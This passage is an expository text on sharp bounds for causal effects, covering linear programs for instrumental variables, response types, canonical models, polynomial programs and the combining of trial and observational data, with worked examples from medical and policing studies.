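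t11 = q(complier, helped) + q(complier, always recovers) + q(always-taker, helped) + q(always-taker, always recovers)

and the types that show 11 in the control group give

c11 = q(defier, helped) + q(defier, always recovers) + q(always-taker, helped) + q(always-taker, always recovers)

The same unknowns appear in both equations because the lottery gives both groups the same mix of types. The full problem, as Balke and Pearl set it up, is:

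minimise (or maximise): total share helped − total share hurt

subject to: the eight equations for c00, …, t11, with every q ≥ 0

The objective and the equations only add and subtract unknowns, so this is a *linear program*. Only six of the eight observed numbers are independent, because each group's four shares add up to 1. The 16 unknowns have 15 degrees of freedom, so six independent equations usually leave many solutions.

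The optimum is the sharp bound because searching over the shares is the same as searching over all compatible models. Every model with this diagram sorts its patients into the 16 types, and their shares satisfy the equations. Conversely, any shares that satisfy the equations define a compatible model, in which each patient draws a type at random, independently of Z. Every local optimum of a linear program is also a global one, so the software can't get stuck at a false optimum, as Duarte and colleagues warned it could in harder problems.

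### From the program to formulas

A solver gives numerical bounds for one table. To get a formula for every table, we can start from how to prove a lower bound. We give each of the eight observed shares a weight, positive or negative. Every type contributes to one control-group share and one drug-group share. It also contributes 1 to the ATE if helped, −1 if hurt and 0 otherwise. If, for every type, the weights on its two shares add up to no more than its contribution to the ATE, then the weighted sum of the observed shares is a lower bound on the ATE.

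Finding the best weights is a second linear program, the *dual* of the first, and by a standard theorem the two have the same optimum. The rules for the weights don't depend on the data. They define a region with finitely many corners, and for any table the best weights are at one of the corners. Balke and Pearl (1997), in *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, enumerated the corners and obtained eight expressions for each bound. Their earlier paper had proposed tracing every decision the simplex algorithm, a standard solver, could make.

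| Lower bound: the largest of | Upper bound: the smallest of |
|---|---|
| t11 + c00 − 1 | 1 − t10 − c01 |
| c11 + t00 − 1 | 1 − c10 − t01 |
| −t10 − t01 | t11 + t00 |
| −c10 − c01 | c11 + c00 |
| c11 − t11 − t01 − c10 − c01 | c11 + c00 + t10 + t00 − c10 |
| t11 − c11 − c01 − t10 − t01 | t11 + t00 + c10 + c00 − t10 |
| t00 − t10 − t01 − c10 − c00 | t11 + t00 + c11 + c01 − t01 |
| c00 − c10 − c01 − t10 − t00 | c11 + c00 + t11 + t01 − c01 |

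The first four rows come from work by Robins and Manski. To derive them, we compute the no-assumption interval for each recovery rate in each group and keep only the values that both groups allow. The last four rows are new, and can be derived by hand. For the fifth lower bound, we start with the patients who show 11 in the control group, who are defiers or always-takers. The always-takers would also show 11 in the drug group, so the defiers make up at least c11 − t11 of the population. Any of these defiers who would recover without the drug would show 01 in the drug group, so the drug helps at least c11 − t11 − t01 of the population. Everyone the drug hurts shows 01 or 10 in the control group, so it hurts at most c01 + c10. Subtracting the most it can hurt from the least it can help gives the bound.

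### Where the program beats the intersection

Consider an invented trial:

| | Took it, recovered | Took it, did not recover | Did not take it, recovered | Did not take it, did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drug group | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

P(Y_1=1) is between 0.5 and 1 according to the control group and between 0 and 0.5 according to the drug group, so it must be 0.5. Both groups put P(Y_0=1) between 0 and 0.5. Intersecting the intervals therefore gives an ATE between 0 and 0.5.

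The linear program gives exactly 0.5, and we can see why by working out which types are present. An always-taker who recovers with the drug would show 11 in the drug group, where nobody does. An always-taker who doesn't recover with the drug would show 10 in the control group, where nobody does. So there are no always-takers. The half of the control group who took the drug must therefore be defiers, and the half of the drug group who took it must be compliers, which accounts for everyone. The defiers recovered when they took the drug and did not recover when they went without, so the drug helps all of them. The compliers recovered in neither group. The drug therefore helps half the population and hurts nobody.

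The intersection method misses this because it compares only recovery rates. For the ATE to be 0, P(Y_0=1) would have to be 0.5. In the control group, half the patients would then recover with or without the drug, and the other half would never recover. In the drug group, the drug would help half the patients and hurt the other half. The groups would have the same two recovery rates but different mixes of patients, whereas a lottery produces the same mix in both.

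Balke and Pearl assumed that Z is independent of all the potential treatments and outcomes jointly. Song, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Categorical Instrumental Variable Model*, report that Richardson and Robins (2014) obtained the same bounds under any one of three weaker conditions. The first is that Z is independent of all the potential outcomes jointly, with no condition on the potential treatments. The second is that, for each combination of z and x, Z is jointly independent of the treatment the patient would take under z and the outcome under x. The third is that some hidden factor is independent of Z and accounts for all the confounding between X and Y. If we assume only that Z is independent of Y_0 and of Y_1 separately, the bounds are generally wider, and in the invented trial they are [0, 0.5].

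Balke and Pearl give a similar example in which the interval shrinks from [0.10, 0.55] to exactly 0.55. They concede that its patients are unusual, since the 55% who comply all benefit from the drug and the other 45% defy their assignment and never recover.

The extra terms can also determine the sign of an effect. In Balke and Pearl's fictional court case, a company mails samples of an antacid to 10% of households. Ulcers then develop in 50% of the people who took the antacid and 26% of those who did not, and in 81% of those who received the sample and 36% of the rest. The bounds on the antacid's average effect on ulcers are [−0.23, −0.15], so it prevents ulcers on average, although the raw percentages suggest that it causes them. The intersection method gives only [−0.36, 0.01], which does not determine the sign. Here too the population is unusual, because receiving the sample lowers the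 share who take the antacid from 64% to 31%.

### Ruling out defiers

In many trials, defiers are unlikely or impossible. Patients in a blinded trial don't know which assignment to defy, and patients without access to the drug can't take it against instructions. If there are no defiers, Balke and Pearl prove that the sharp bounds are always the first row of the table:

t11 + c00 − 1 ≤ ATE ≤ 1 − t10 − c01

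The width of this interval is the share of the drug group who don't take the drug plus the share of the control group who do. With perfect compliance, the interval is a single number.

Assuming there are no defiers doesn't narrow the interval. Without defiers, moving a patient from the control group to the drug group can only change X from 0 to 1, so t11 ≥ c11, t10 ≥ c10, c01 ≥ t01 and c00 ≥ t00. Whenever a table satisfies these four inequalities, the first row gives the sharp bounds with or without the assumption. If a table violates one of them, either some patients are defiers or the instrument is invalid. The invented trial violates the first, since c11 is 0.5 and t11 is 0.

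What the assumption does buy is a different quantity. It determines the share of each compliance type and the average effect among compliers:

effect among compliers = [P(Y=1 | Z=1) − P(Y=1 | Z=0)] / [P(X=1 | Z=1) − P(X=1 | Z=0)]

Many economists report this number. Song and colleagues object that it is of limited help in deciding whom to treat, because applying it requires judging whether a new patient would have been a complier in the trial. It also doesn't give the effect of treating everyone.

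Richardson and Robins (2010), in *Analysis of the Binary Instrumental Variable Model*, compute which shares of defiers the data allow instead of assuming a share. They use a study of 2,861 patients in which some physicians received a card asking them to remind patients about flu shots. About 19% of patients got the shot without the card and 31% with it. The share of defiers could be anywhere from 0.05% to 19%. The lower bound is above zero only because the share of patients who were vaccinated and later hospitalised was 2.16% without the card and 2.11% with it, a gap that could easily be chance. An effect of zero among compliers is possible unless defiers are rare.

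With these counts, the bounds on how much vaccination changes the chance of avoiding hospital are [−0.64, 0.24]. Some critics find such bounds too extreme. The upper bound corresponds to the case where every never-taker would avoid hospital if vaccinated and every always-taker would be hospitalized if unvaccinated. Richardson and Robins suggest studying how the bounds vary with the shares of the types. This does not rule out the extreme outcomes, because we never observe never-takers with the vaccine or always-takers without it.

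### Two real trials

Balke and Pearl applied their formulas to data on 337 people from a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug. A person counted as treated if they were in the drug group and took more than a cutoff amount, set about midway between the smallest and largest amounts taken. The outcome was a fall in cholesterol of at least 28 units.

| | Untreated, no fall | Untreated, fall | Treated, no fall | Treated, fall |
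|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo group | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug group | 0.315 | 0.073 | 0.139 | 0.473 |

Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, so P(Y_0=1) is exactly 0.081. In the drug group, 47.3% took it and had the fall, and 38.8% did not take enough, so P(Y_1=1) is between 0.473 and 0.861. The ATE is therefore in [0.392, 0.780]. The difference in outcome rates between treated and untreated people is 0.662. If Balke and Pearl had known only the two differences between the groups, 0.612 in treatment rate and 0.465 in outcome rate, the interval would have been [0.077, 0.853].

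The lower bound is impressive, since it means that at least 39 more people per 100 would have the fall with the drug than without it. Balke and Pearl write that this guarantee "does not rest on any assumed model", which goes too far, because it depends on the instrument being valid. They acknowledge that the result can't be used to recommend a particular dose, because X=1 covers every dose above the cutoff.

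The colorectal screening trial that Swanson, Holme and colleagues (2015) analyse in *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* has the same structure. Norwegian researchers randomly invited some of 98,792 people aged 50 to 64 to a single bowel examination, and the others had no access to it. About two thirds of those invited attended. The outcome is colorectal cancer within ten years, so a negative effect is a benefit. For ages 55 to 64, the counts were:

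| | People | Cancers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not invited | 41,089 | 593 | 1.4% |
| Invited, not screened | 4,806 | 74 | 1.5% |
| Invited, screened | 8,846 | 97 | 1.1% |

Without assumptions, the effect of screening on the risk is between −17.2 and 82.8 percentage points. With the instrument, the risk is 1.4% without screening and between 0.7% and 35.9% with screening, so the effect is between −0.7 and 34.5 points. Averaging the bounds over both age groups gives −0.6 to 37.0 points. For death from any cause, the effect is between −5.1 and 32.6 points.

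Compliance was similar in the two trials, and so are the widths of the intervals, 0.39 and 0.35. Only the cholestyramine interval excludes zero, because cholestyramine's effect is large enough to show despite the missing information, whereas screening can lower a 1.4% risk by at most 1.4 percentage points. The instrument still gives a useful upper bound on the benefit of screening, which is half of the original risk.

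The upper bound is far less informative. It is reached only if all 4,806 people who declined the examination would have got cancer if screened, although 1.5% of them got it without screening. Swanson and colleagues consider assumptions about how screening would have affected this group. If it would not have raised their risk, the effect for ages 55 to 64 is between −0.7 and −0.2 points, which rules out harm. This assumption is plausible but not certain, since an examination can also find cancers that would otherwise have gone undiagnosed.

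The exclusion restriction is less plausible here than in a blinded trial. Swanson and colleagues point out that an invitation letter might by itself make people more aware of cancer and lead them to change their habits.

### How data can refute an instrument

No data can prove that an instrument is valid, but some data can show that it isn't. Suppose 70% of the control group took the drug and recovered, and 60% of the drug group took it and did not. If the instrument is valid, at least 70% of the population would recover with the drug and at least 60% would not, which is impossible. In general, the following *instrumental inequalities* must hold:

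c11 + t10 ≤ 1, c10 + t11 ≤ 1, c01 + t00 ≤ 1, c00 + t01 ≤ 1

Balke and Pearl prove that when Z, X and Y each take two values, a table satisfies all four inequalities if and only if some model with a valid instrument can produce it. If a table violates any of them, the linear program has no solution.

A table can violate at most one of the four inequalities. Richardson and Robins showed that, if the randomisation is sound, a violation for X=0 means that assignment directly affects the outcomes of some never-takers, and a violation for X=1 means the same for always-takers. The inequalities cannot detect direct effects on compliers or defiers, so satisfying them is weak evidence that the instrument is valid, especially in a trial where most people comply.

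The cholestyramine data only just pass, with c00 + t01 = 0.992. If assignment has no direct effect, never-takers who had the fall make up 7.3% of the placebo group as well. Only 8.1% of the placebo group had the fall, so compliers who had it can make up only 0.8% of the group. The rate without the drug would then be about 19% among never-takers and 1% among compliers. More likely, some people below the cutoff still took enough of the drug to lower their cholesterol, which would violate the exclusion restriction. The interval [0.392, 0.780] doesn't use their outcomes, so it still holds for doses above the cutoff compared with none. The formula for the effect among compliers uses those outcomes, so its estimate of 0.465/0.612 = 0.76 is harder to trust.

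### More than two categories

Many instruments and treatments have more than two values. Song and colleagues found a compact description of the possible potential outcomes when Z, X and Y each have finitely many. Number the treatments 1 to K, and choose a set of outcomes V_k for each. Then for every value z of the instrument,

P(Y_1 in V_1, …, Y_K in V_K) ≤ P(X=1, Y in V_1 | Z=z) + … + P(X=K, Y in V_K | Z=z)

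These inequalities are necessary because, if all of a person's potential outcomes lie in the chosen sets, their observed outcome lies in the set for whichever treatment they take. Song and colleagues prove that the inequalities are also sufficient, so minimising or maximising an effect subject to them gives sharp bounds.

In the invented trial from earlier, this settles the answer without the compliance types:

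- The share who always recover is at most t01 + t11 = 0.
- The share whom the drug hurts is at most c01 + c10 = 0.
- The share whom it helps is at most t00 + t11 = 0.5.
- The share who never recover is at most c00 + c10 = 0.5.

The four shares must add up to 1, so the drug helps exactly half.

The number of inequalities grows linearly with the number of instrument values. With three treatments and three outcomes, 333 inequalities are enough for each instrument value, whereas an earlier general method needed more than 100 million.

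Song and colleagues apply their method to an experiment in Minneapolis in the early 1980s. In each of 313 domestic violence cases, police officers received a recommended response chosen by lottery, but they could do something else. The entries show how many suspects reoffended within six months.

| Recommended | Arrested | Advised | Sent away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 10 of 91 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 1 |
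| Advise | 3 of 18 | 15 of 84 | 3 of 6 |
| Send away | 5 of 26 | 1 of 5 | 20 of 82 |

To compare advising with sending away, we can apply the formulas for two treatments to their shares of all cases, arrests included. These bounds are valid but not generally sharp. Deleting the arrests first would be wrong, because the recommendation affects who gets arrested, so the remaining suspects would no longer be comparable across the rows.

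The simple intersection method puts the reoffending rate between 10.9% and 12.0% if police arrested everyone, between 13.9% and 36.1% if they advised everyone, and between 17.7% and 45.1% if they sent everyone away. Even with this simple method, the upper bound for arrest is below the lower bounds for the other two. Officers' discretion therefore can't explain why arrest has the lowest rate, but chance might, because the 10.9% comes from only 10 reoffenders among 92 cases.

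*Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (2026) proves that any sharp formula of this kind for the ATE needs a number of terms that grows exponentially with the number of outcome values. The linear program grows more slowly. With a two-valued instrument and treatment and ten outcome values, it has only 4 × 10² = 400 unknowns, which a solver can handle easily. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, MRCIEU's R package *bpbounds* computes the bounds for instruments with two or three values. It also covers the case where the treatment and outcome were measured in separate studies. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) combines instruments that have several categories with a limit on the strength of hidden confounding. Other causal diagrams can lead to products of unknowns, but Bellot gives conditions under which a single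 linear program is still enough.

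## Bounds for any causal diagram with discrete variables

The method that gives the sixteen types of patient in the instrument problem works for any causal diagram whose observed variables each take finitely many values. Only finitely many response types matter, so the search over all compatible models becomes an optimisation over a finite list of numbers. The difficulty of this optimisation depends on the diagram and the query.

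### From hidden factors to response types

Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Non-Parametric Methods for Partial Identification of Causal Effects*, give an example with a continuous hidden factor U, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An untreated patient recovers if U is between 0 and 2, and a treated patient recovers if U is between 1 and 3. Cutting the line at 0, 1, 2 and 3 sorts everyone into the four familiar types:

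| Value of U | Untreated | Treated | Type | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | recovers | does not | hurt | 0.341 |
| 1 to 2 | recovers | recovers | always recovers | 0.136 |
| 2 to 3 | does not | recovers | helped | 0.021 |
| below 0 or above 3 | does not | does not | never recovers | 0.501 |

The ATE is 0.021 − 0.341 = −0.32. A variable with four values, whose probabilities are these shares, could replace U without changing the result of any intervention on the treatment. If U also influences who gets treated, the types must also include how treatment responds, as they did for the instrument.

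A model that replaces the hidden factors with finitely many types in this way is called a *canonical model*. Balke and Pearl used one for the instrument diagram. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) proves that every structural causal model whose observed variables take finitely many values has an equivalent canonical model. The two models have the same diagram and give the same probabilities for all observations, interventions and combinations of potential outcomes.

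The proof is less obvious when two independent hidden causes affect the same variable, because the variable's response type then depends on both. Suppose all three variables are binary in the diagram Z → X → Y, where one hidden cause affects Z and Y and another affects X and Y. Z has 2 possible responses, X has 4 and Y has 4, so there are 32 joint types. For any fixed value of the first hidden cause, averaging over the second gives a list of 32 shares, one for each type. The population's shares are an average of these lists over all values of the first hidden cause. By a theorem of Carathéodory, at most 32 of the lists are needed to produce the same average, so the first hidden cause needs at most 32 values. The same argument applies to the second.

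### How fast the number of types grows

If a variable has m possible values and its observed causes have n combinations of values, it has mⁿ response functions. A binary variable with k binary observed causes therefore has 2^(2^k) response functions. In the last column below, k + 1 binary variables share one hidden cause, and each variable directly affects all later ones.

| Binary causes k | Response functions | Joint types for all k + 1 variables |
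|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 128 |
| 3 | 256 | 32,768 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2,147,483,648 |

The number of types also grows quickly as the categories get finer. A variable with two causes has 16 response functions if all three variables are binary, and 19,683 if each has three values.

Canonical models allow every response type, including types an expert might rule out. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, without hidden confounding, in which ruling out a type conflicts with data on 700 patients. Doctors treated 75% of the men and 48% of the women. Suppose an expert rules out patients whom doctors would treat regardless of gender. Every treated man must then belong to the type that gets treatment only if male. That type makes up 75% of the population, so at least 75% of the women should have gone untreated,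 but only 52% did.

Zaffalon and colleagues also argue that bounds can fail if they ignore such restrictions. Given the data, the treatment helps at most 1.5% of patients. They construct a model with fewer response types in which it helps 15%, and say that this model could plausibly have produced the data. But in their model 47% of treated women recover, whereas in the data only 1 of 110 did. Their model is therefore not a counterexample to the 1.5% bound, which holds for every model that reproduces the data.

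### Where products of unknowns come from

Write u = (u₁, …, u_m) for the values of the m hidden causes. Their joint probability is a product because the diagram treats them as independent. The general problem is:

minimise or maximise: the sum of P(u₁) × … × P(u_m) over every u for which the query event happens

subject to: for each cell v of the observed table, the sum of P(u₁) × … × P(u_m) over every u that produces v equals P(v)

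The probabilities of each hidden cause must also be non-negative and add up to 1. If two hidden causes affect the same variable, we also don't know how they combine. Zhang and colleagues represent this with extra unknowns that are 0 or 1. Duarte and colleagues assign the variable to one of its hidden causes and treat the other as if it were observed.

The problem is a linear program when there is a single hidden cause, because its objective and constraints are sums of unknowns. With several hidden causes, they can include products of unknowns, and the problem becomes a *polynomial program*.

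For a small example, suppose the 1,000 patients from the drug table also have a skin condition, and 40% of them used a cream for it. Half of the users healed, so the healing rate if everyone used the cream, q, lies in [0.20, 0.80]. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug, p, lies in [0.30, 0.90], as before. Assume that the hidden factors behind the cream are independent of those behind the drug. If everyone received both treatments, the share of patients for whom both worked or both failed would be

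pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The largest value is 0.74, at p = 0.90 and q = 0.80, and the smallest is 0.26, at p = 0.90 and q = 0.20. The sharp bounds are therefore [0.26, 0.74].

Products of unknowns also arise when the query is a ratio with an unknown denominator. For example, the effect among compliers is the share of the population who are compliers helped by the drug, minus the share who are compliers hurt by it, all divided by the share who are compliers. If we call the effect s, we can remove the fraction by requiring that s times the share of compliers equal the difference in the numerator, but this constraint contains a product of two unknowns.

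Duarte and colleagues simulated an instrument problem in which some patients were defiers. The true ATE was −0.25, and the true effect among compliers was −0.36. With a valid instrument, the bounds were [−0.55, −0.15] on the ATE but [−1, 1] on the effect among compliers. When they added the false assumption of no defiers, their program reported that no model fitted the data. The usual estimator of the effect among compliers gave −0.74 without warning.

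### Errors in opposite directions

If a search for extreme models stops too early, the interval is too narrow. In the drug and cream example, a search for the maximum might start with p and q both below one half and make small changes that increase the answer. It would lower both rates until it reached p = 0.30 and q = 0.20, where the answer is 0.62. Every small permitted change from there lowers the answer, so the search would stop, although 0.74 is possible. A search for the minimum can get stuck at 0.38 in the same way.

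A *relaxation* simplifies the problem by allowing more models than the diagram does, so its interval is never too narrow but may be too wide. One relaxation merges all the hidden causes into one, which removes the products. In the example, the data include the results of both treatments only for the 16% of patients who took both, half of whom had the same result from each. With a merged hidden cause, everyone else could have the same result from both treatments or different results.

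| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Search that gets stuck at both ends | [0.38, 0.62] |
| Sharp bounds | [0.26, 0.74] |
| Hidden causes merged | [0.08, 0.92] |

Merging the hidden causes into one loses the constraints implied by their independence. Zhang and Bareinboim give the example of the diagram Z → X → Y, where Z and X share one hidden cause, and X and Y share another. If an intervention sets X to 1, Z and Y must be independent. In a merged model, a single coin flip could determine both Z and Y, making them always equal.

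Zaffalon and colleagues start with random probabilities for the hidden causes and adjust them with expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for fitting models with hidden variables, until the model fits the data as well as possible. They then compute the query, repeat the process from many starting points, and report the range of answers. If every run fits the data exactly, this range lies within the sharp bounds but may be narrower, and more runs can widen it. Searches with neural networks can also give a range that is too narrow.

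### Certified bounds from branch and bound

Duarte and colleagues' Python package, *autobounds*, searches for compatible models with extreme answers. At the same time, it uses a method called *branch and bound* to prove that whole regions of the search space cannot contain more extreme answers.

In the drug and cream example, when p is between 0.30 and 0.40 and q is between 0.20 and 0.30, pq is at most 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 and (1 − p)(1 − q) is at most 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, so their sum is at most 0.68. If the search has already found a model that reaches 0.74, it can discard this whole region, including the false peak at 0.62. If the search can't rule out a region, it divides the region into smaller ones and computes a tighter limit for each. The package uses more efficient limits based on linear functions that lie above or below the query.

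At any moment, autobounds has an outer interval, which it has proved to be valid, and an inner interval between the most extreme models it has found. The sharp bounds are between the two. The package reports

ε = (width of outer interval) / (width of inner interval) − 1

If the outer interval were [0.20, 0.80] and the inner one [0.26, 0.74], ε would be 0.60/0.48 − 1 = 0.25. The outer interval would then be at most 25% wider than the sharp one. When ε reaches zero, the bounds are sharp. Users who stop the program early can still report the outer interval.

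The autobounds program solved several test problems in seconds. In one, data were missing on both treatment and outcome, and whether the outcome was missing depended on its value. An older method gave bounds of [−0.72, 0.40] for the ATE, but autobounds gave a single value, −0.25. Duarte and colleagues had rediscovered a special case of a little-known result by other researchers.

Such speed isn't guaranteed. Zaffalon and colleagues prove that computing the effects of interventions is NP-hard, even when the diagram has no loops if you ignore the direction of the arrows. No known algorithm can solve every large instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.

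### Many small models instead of one large one

Zeitler and Silva (2022), in *The Causal Marginal Polytope for Bounding Treatment Effects*, build a separate canonical model for each set of three variables instead of one model of all the variables. They use linear constraints to make the models agree wherever they overlap. For example, two models that each contain X and Y must agree on the probability of Y under each intervention on X.

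The method is a relaxation because small models can be consistent with each other even when no single model contains them all. For example, take three coins that each land heads half the time. Any two of them could always land differently, but this could not hold for all three pairs at once.

Six binary variables have 20 subsets of three, with 128 types each, so the linear program has 2,560 unknowns. A full model of six fully connected variables would have 2⁶³. Zeitler and Silva give 2³¹, which is the number for five variables. In a simulation with four variables, requiring the small models to agree raised the lower bound on one interventional probability from 0.3 to 0.6.

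A small model cannot use independences that involve variables outside it. If X₁ accounts for all the confounding between X₂ and X₃, a model without X₁ has to treat X₂ and X₃ as confounded. Zeitler and Silva suggest asking experts how weak particular effects or confounders are, and adding the answers as limits. In their simulation, a limit that was too strict produced invalid intervals, so adding limits can make the relaxation unsafe.

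### When one linear program is enough

Some diagrams with several hidden causes still lead to a linear program. Sachs and colleagues (2023) found sufficient conditions for this. Their R package, *causaloptim*, produces formulas for the bounds by listing the corners of the dual program, as Balke and Pearl did for the instrumental-variable diagram.

Bellot's 2026 paper gives conditions that are both sufficient and necessary, for a large class of diagrams. A *confounded group* is a set of variables connected by chains of two-headed arrows, and the result covers diagrams in which each group has at most two hidden causes. The query must be a probability of potential outcomes, or a weighted sum of such probabilities, possibly divided by a known probability. The first three steps simplify the problem:

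1. Delete any hidden cause that affects only variables that another hidden cause also affects.
2. Drop every group that doesn't matter to the query, or that matters only through variables with no observed causes. The data already give the distribution of those variables.
3. Look for variables without hidden confounding whose response the query needs under only one setting at a time. Replace their response types with the observed conditional probabilities.

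The remaining groups and the query must then pass three tests.

A group can safely be dropped only if it can reproduce any conditional probabilities for its variables that could appear in the data. Otherwise, dropping it might hide a conflict between the data and the diagram. For example, the query P(Z=1) in the instrument diagram doesn't depend on X or Y. But suppose everyone takes the drug whatever their assignment, and patients recover only in the control group. No valid instrument can produce these data, yet a program that had dropped X and Y would report P(Z=1) without a warning.

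We can check this from the diagram. If the group has one hidden cause, each outside variable that directly affects some member must, for every other member, either affect it directly or be downstream of it. If the group has two hidden causes, it must also meet two further requirements. First, an arrow must join every variable that only the first hidden cause affects to every variable that only the second affects. The second requirement applies to each variable A that both hidden causes affect. Some other members may have no arrow from A and have an outside cause that doesn't directly affect A. These members must not include both a variable affected only by the first hidden cause and a variable affected only by the second.

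To pass the test, each remaining group must consist of one unconfounded variable, have one hidden cause, or have two hidden causes, one of which affects every member that has an observed cause. In the last case, any variable that only the other hidden cause affects has no observed causes, so its response type is its observed value. Expressing the independence of the hidden causes then only requires multiplying an unknown by a known number, so the program stays linear.

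Finally, after we substitute everything the data determine, the query must not contain a product of unknowns from different groups. The drug and cream query fails this test because the data determine neither p nor q.

Bellot proves that, when every combination of values has a positive probability, the simplified linear program always gives the sharp bounds and detects incompatible data if and only if all three tests succeed. Assumptions that set the shares of some response types to zero, such as MTR or the absence of defiers, don't change this result. Bellot's Python package, *partialid*, runs the tests, uses a harder kind of program if they fail, and reports whether the interval is sharp. Groups with three or more hidden causes remain an open problem.

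### A mediator with and without its own hidden cause

Suppose a drug X affects blood pressure W, which affects whether a patient stays healthy, Y. An unobserved factor influences both X and W, but nothing unobserved links Y to either of them. The diagram is X → W → Y together with X ↔ W. Bellot's numbers are:

| | W=0 | W=1 |
|---|---|---|
| X=0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| X=1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| P(Y=1 given W) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

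The query is the ATE of X on Y. Each of its two terms involves Y under only one setting of X, and Y is unconfounded, so we can replace Y's response types with 0.4 and 0.6. This leaves no products and only one group, X and W, which has one hidden cause, so the problem passes all the tests.

The program is small enough to solve by hand. If everyone received x, the share who stay healthy would be

P(Y_x=1) = 0.4 + 0.2 × P(W_x=1)

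so the ATE of X on Y is 0.2 times the ATE of X on W. The no-assumption formula puts the ATE of X on W between −(0.15 + 0.25) = −0.40 and 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Multiplying by 0.2 gives sharp bounds of [−0.080, 0.120].

If the hidden causes are merged into one unobserved factor that may affect X, W and Y, the interval widens to [−0.480, 0.520]. Data on X and Y alone would give the same bounds, since 0.23 of patients took the drug and did not stay healthy, and 0.25 stayed healthy without it. Measuring the mediator therefore does not narrow the bounds unless we can rule out hidden factors that link it to the outcome.

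The original diagram also implies that Y is independent of X given W, which the data satisfy. This independence would be a coincidence in the merged diagram, so it is some evidence that the hidden causes are separate.

Another query about the same diagram, the share of patients X helps, involves products of unknowns. Let a be the share of patients in whom X raises W, and b the share in whom it lowers W. Let c be the share in whom raising W would help Y, and d the share in whom it would hurt. X helps a patient if it raises W and raising W helps, or if it lowers W and raising W hurts, so the share helped is ac + bd. The data determine that c − d is 0.2, but they don't determine c or d separately. The ATE is therefore linear in the unknowns, since it equals (a − b)(c − d) = 0.2(a − b), but the share helped is not. Its bounds are still easy to find here, because a, b, c and d can all reach their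 largest values together. The lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.52.

Merging costs much less in some of Bellot's other examples:

| Diagram | Query | Separate hidden causes | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → W → Y, X ↔ W | ATE of X on Y | [−0.080, 0.120] | [−0.480, 0.520] |
| Z → X → Y, Z ↔ X, X ↔ Y | P(Y_1=1, Z=0) | [0.215, 0.468] | [0.086, 0.558] |
| X → W → Y, X ↔ W, W ↔ Y | P(Y=1) + P(W=1) if X=1 | [0.800, 1.600] | [0.750, 1.600] |

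In the second row, Z is an instrument that shares a hidden cause with the treatment but not with the outcome. The interval is the same as if a lottery had set Z.

### When part of the diagram is unknown

If an analyst is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the diagram, the safe choice is to include it, because the diagram still allows the arrow's effect to be zero. The interval may widen but remains valid. If an arrow's direction is uncertain, the analyst can compute the bounds for each possible diagram and report an interval that covers them all. For the drug table, the no-assumption bounds already cover both directions. If recovery influenced who took the drug but the drug did not influence recovery, P(Y_1=1) would be the overall recovery rate of 0.50, which is inside [0.30, 0.90].

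The data can also narrow down the possible diagrams, because different diagrams can imply different independences between variables. Diagrams that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and a *partial ancestral graph* summarises what they have in common. To learn this graph from data, analysts assume *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the diagram and not from effects that happen to cancel out.

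Bellot's work on Markov equivalence derives bounds directly from a partial ancestral graph. These bounds are never wider than the no-assumption bounds. In one example with an intervention on three variables, the graph implies that only one of them, Z, adds to the width, so the width falls from 1 − P(x, w, z) to 1 − P(z). If an eighth of people have all three values and half have Z = z, the width falls from 0.875 to 0.50.

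Bellot also used data on signalling proteins in cells to predict the effect of inactivating a protein called PKC. The probability that three other proteins would all have low activity was between 0.021 and 0.086, and the probability that all three would have high activity was between 0.112 and 0.312. The biologists' consensus diagram gives single values of 0.044 and 0.186, which lie inside these intervals. The intervals do not account for sampling error or the possibility that the method learned the wrong graph.

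These bounds are valid for every diagram in the class, but in general nobody knows whether they are sharp. Computing sharp bounds for each diagram separately would answer this. Bellot shows that many of the diagrams are redundant, because adding hidden causes without breaking any independence produces a diagram that allows every model the original did, and more. With more than a handful of variables, though, there are probably still too many diagrams left to compute bounds for each.

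### Adding the results of experiments

An experiment does not change the hidden factors, so its results add equations with the same unknowns. Zhang and colleagues allow any combination of observational and experimental data to be expressed as such equations, and they approximate the bounds by randomly sampling canonical models.

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000; online 2013) solved the linear program for one treatment and one outcome. The unknowns are the shares of patients with each of the eight combinations of X, Y_0 and Y_1. They derived formulas for several queries, including the share of patients whom the treatment helps.

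Suppose a trial in the same population as the drug table finds that 60% recover with the drug and 55% without it. The ATE is then 0.05. The bounds on the shares helped and hurt are:

| Data | Share helped | Share hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Table alone | [0, 0.70] | [0, 0.30] |
| Trial alone | [0.05, 0.45] | [0, 0.40] |
| Both | [0.10, 0.35] | [0.05, 0.30] |

The combined data prove that the drug harms at least 5% of patients, which neither source can show alone. According to the trial, 55% of the population would recover without the drug. In the table, 20% of the population recovered without taking the drug, so the other 35% must be among the 40% who took it. But 10% of the population took the drug and did not recover. Both groups fall within the same 40%, so at least 5% of the population must be in both, and the drug harmed these patients.

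This argument holds only if the trial and the table describe the same population. If the trial had found that 95% recover with the drug, the program would have had no solution, because the table limits that rate to 90%. Barring sampling error, that would mean the trial had recruited different patients or the drug had worked differently in the trial.

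## Limiting how strong the hidden confounding can be

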